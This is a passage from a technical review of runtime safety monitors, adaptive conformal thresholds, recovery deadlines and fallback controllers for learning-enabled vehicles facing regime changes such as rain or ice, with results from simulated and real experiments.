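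Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position from camera images, and its 40,000 training images all showed clear mornings. In a demonstration without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The tolerated errors were 1.3 m from the centre line and 7 degrees in heading. The team calibrated the monitor on 100 runs with varied weather and tested it on 900 more.

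The share of missed failures stayed below the bound for every value of δ. False alarms were close to zero even when the bound was as low as 5%. With a bound of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway in the runs shown. In more than 80% of the runs where the fallback stopped the aircraft, it would have left the runway without the fallback. The other stops were unnecessary, because an error can exceed the tolerance without leading to an accident.

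The calibration and test runs had the same mix of weather. The method therefore handled a change from clear sky to rain within a run, but the experiment doesn't cover weather missing from the calibration runs. For such weather, the bound includes the TV term, which nobody can calculate in advance.

In the running example, the tolerated error could be 0.6 m, which the car exceeds about every seven or eight seconds on ice. The car would always keep a gap large enough to brake safely on ice. It would also need a signal that rises before the first error above 0.6 m, because it detects each error only a second later.

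### Adapting the switching threshold

Both of these monitors keep their initial threshold. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), which changes the threshold during operation. ACoFi builds on a learned safety filter, a neural network that gives each proposed action a safety value. A positive value means the system can still avoid failure. An ordinary filter switches to a learned safe policy whenever the proposed action's value falls below a fixed threshold.

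ACoFi compares each value from the network with the value that the network assigns to the new state one step later. If the earlier value was too high, the difference becomes a score. The filter adds a quantile of past scores to its threshold, and adaptive conformal inference sets the level of that quantile. After several misses, the threshold becomes infinite and the safe policy takes over for at least one step.

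In the first experiment, a simulated car steered past two obstacles using overhead images. Huriot and colleagues disturbed its speed, steering or both in ways that the training data did not include. The table gives average step counts over 16 runs of about 600 steps each, with a target miss rate of 20%. A step counts as unsafe if its learned safety value is below the required minimum.

| Disturbance | Unsafe, fixed threshold | Unsafe, ACoFi | In fallback, fixed threshold | In fallback, ACoFi |
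|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

ACoFi had fewer unsafe steps in every condition, but it also used the fallback more. A higher fixed threshold would also have reduced unsafe steps and increased fallback use, but the comparison includes only one fixed threshold, chosen to balance safety against progress.

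A harder task, in which a car had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles, provides better evidence. Runs of 1,000 steps averaged 140 unsafe steps with the fixed threshold and 20 to 54 with ACoFi, depending on the target miss rate. The fallback was in control for 435 steps with the fixed threshold and for 416 to 463 with ACoFi, so the improvement came mainly from switching at better moments. With either filter, the car reached only about one goal per run, compared with about six without any fallback.

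The method guarantees that, in the long run, the network overestimates safety by more than the quantile in at most the target share of steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee, and they don't assume that the learned policy is safe. The network also supplies the values used as ground truth. If it assigns safe values to an icy road both before and after each step, the scores stay small and the threshold doesn't rise.

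### Giving an adapting controller time to recover

A controller that recalibrates online may recover without a handover. For example, adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.05 brings the car's coverage on ice back to 80% in about nine seconds. An engineer can therefore leave the adapting controller running after the alarm and switch to the fallback only if calibration has not returned by a recovery deadline.

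Split conformal prediction can set the deadline from past recoveries. The engineer records 99 drives onto ice and notes how long the controller took to recover after each alarm. If the 90th smallest time is 20 seconds, a new recovery of the same kind has at least a 90% chance of taking no longer than that. If the controller never recovered in a drive, its recovery time counts as infinite, so with ten or more such drives, no finite deadline has this guarantee. A missed deadline suggests that the car has met a change unlike those in the record.

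The deadline limits how long a recovery takes but not what happens during it, so the timing condition must also include the deadline. In the example with a 1 m/s closing speed, a nine-second detection delay and a 20-second deadline raise the required gap to 32.1 m. A car with a smaller gap should hand over to the fallback controller immediately or widen its margin while it recovers.

*From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026), a review of control methods with fixed deadlines, lists what a theory of recovery should specify, including which changes a system can recover from in time, how much braking or steering power it needs in reserve, what error it can't avoid while recovering, and the minimum time between changes. For example, a car that needs 20 seconds to recover but crosses a frozen bridge every 15 seconds would reach the next bridge before it had recovered from the last.

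A deadline can also apply to the safety calculation. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) considers a cruise controller that recalculates its proof of safety only from time to time. The method converts each proof into a time budget, and the fallback takes over if a new proof might not arrive before the budget runs out.

### Predicting violations of a specification

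An unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily dangerous. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart and then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these settings, the pole stayed up even though the movements became very different from those in training, so a monitor that flags unfamiliar data would have raised unnecessary alarms.

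One proposal is to predict violations of the safety requirement directly. The engineer writes the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. Each formula has a robustness value, which is positive if the system meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. If the requirement is that the gap stay above 2 m for the next five seconds, the robustness is the smallest gap during those five seconds, minus 2 m.

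Suppose the car predicts gaps of 2.9, 2.7, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.8 m, which give a predicted robustness of 0.5 m. If past predictions of robustness were too high by at most 0.6 m in 90% of cases, the lower limit is −0.1 m and the monitor raises an alarm. Lin and colleagues adjust this limit with adaptive conformal inference. Adaptive conformal inference alone would produce more false alarms in new conditions, so they also add prediction models during operation and choose among them. In simulations of cars avoiding collisions, the combination detected most violations in time and raised fewer false alarms than adaptive conformal inference alone.

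A specification monitor can raise an alarm before the first violation, but it needs a prediction that still works after the regime change. The limit also adapts more slowly when predictions are made several seconds ahead, because each one can be checked only after that time has passed.

Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, use such predictions to correct single actions instead of handing over control. A learned controller sets the throttle of a simulated F-16, which must hold its airspeed within a given band at the end of each run. At each step, a shield searches for a throttle setting that keeps the robustness positive even at the worst end of the conformal interval. In the hardest scenario, with a different aerodynamic model, sensor noise and delays, the aircraft met the requirement in 95% of runs with this shield, 75%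 with a shield that only limited how fast the throttle could change, and 60% without a shield.

Each figure comes from 20 runs, so the gap between the two shields is 19 successes against 15, which could be due to chance. The shield's interval had a nominal level of only 70% and came from undisturbed flights, so its coverage guarantee doesn't apply to the hardest scenario, and the good result there is purely empirical. In undisturbed flight, the aircraft took 6.3 seconds to settle at a new speed with the shield, compared with 2.3 seconds without it.

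### Returning to normal control

In the original Simplex arrangement, the fallback stays in control permanently. That may suit an aircraft that can land, but a car would end its journey at the first false alarm. If each false alarm instead leads to 100 seconds of fallback, and false alarms come every 1,000 seconds on average, the car spends about 9% of its dry-road driving in fallback.

Phan and colleagues describe two rules for switching back to the capable controller. One simulates that controller for a number of steps and returns control if the simulation triggers no new handover. The other waits until the system is well inside the recoverable region. Both rules are stricter than checking that the reason for the handover has gone, and this strictness prevents rapid switching back and forth. While the fallback is in control, their method also retrains the capable controller on the actions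 it would have taken, with a penalty for unrecoverable ones.

These rules work when the capable controller made a mistake in a known environment. After a regime change, they can return control too early because the simulation still uses the old model. For example, a simulation that assumes dry-road braking would wrongly predict that a car on ice is safe.

The car should first recalibrate and then test the new intervals on fresh outcomes. For example, it could return to normal control if at most six of 30 outcomes fall outside their intervals. Correct 90% intervals pass this test 97% of the time, while the old dry-road intervals pass it on ice only about 1% of the time. The test keeps the car in fallback for 30 seconds, which is a short delay for that reliability. Its weakness is that errors may be smaller in fallback, which drives more gently than the normal controller and keeps larger gaps.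 Pedestrians were likewise easier to predict when the simulated car kept its distance. A cautious engineer would therefore return control in stages, starting with a wide margin.

SODA-MPC returns to normal control as soon as disagreement falls below the threshold, which let it recover from a false alarm in one run. Fallback-Safe MPC never returns to normal control within a run. Sinha and colleagues leave switching back to future work because it would require a more complex statistical analysis.

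### Fallbacks that are themselves unsafe

A fallback can create new dangers. Emergency braking on ice may cause a skid or a rear-end collision, and a drone that lands immediately may come down on a road. Sinha and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that some fallback, such as handing over to a human, is always safe.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out that model predictive control and neural networks work well in practice but are hard to verify in advance. They show that checks during operation can replace advance verification, so engineers can use such controllers as fallbacks. These checks need a model of the system, so they too have to allow for ice.

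Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, verify only the fallback. Their method computes a tube of states around a reference path. From anywhere in the tube, the fallback brings the system back to the path at a guaranteed exponential rate. At a rate of 0.5 per second, for example, the distance from the path falls to a tenth after 4.6 seconds, and the engineer can use this time in the timing condition. The capable controller may do anything as long as the system stays in the tube, and the method schedules the handover before the system would leave it.

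In November 2026 they reported tests in the rain on a full-size autonomous racing car, which the fallback repeatedly brought back from the limits of its grip. Such evidence from a real vehicle on a slippery surface is rare. The approach suits regime change because engineers need an accurate model only for the fallback, which can drive gently enough to stay where models are reliable. The guarantee allows for some disturbance and model error, but a tube computed for a wet track may be too large for an icy one.
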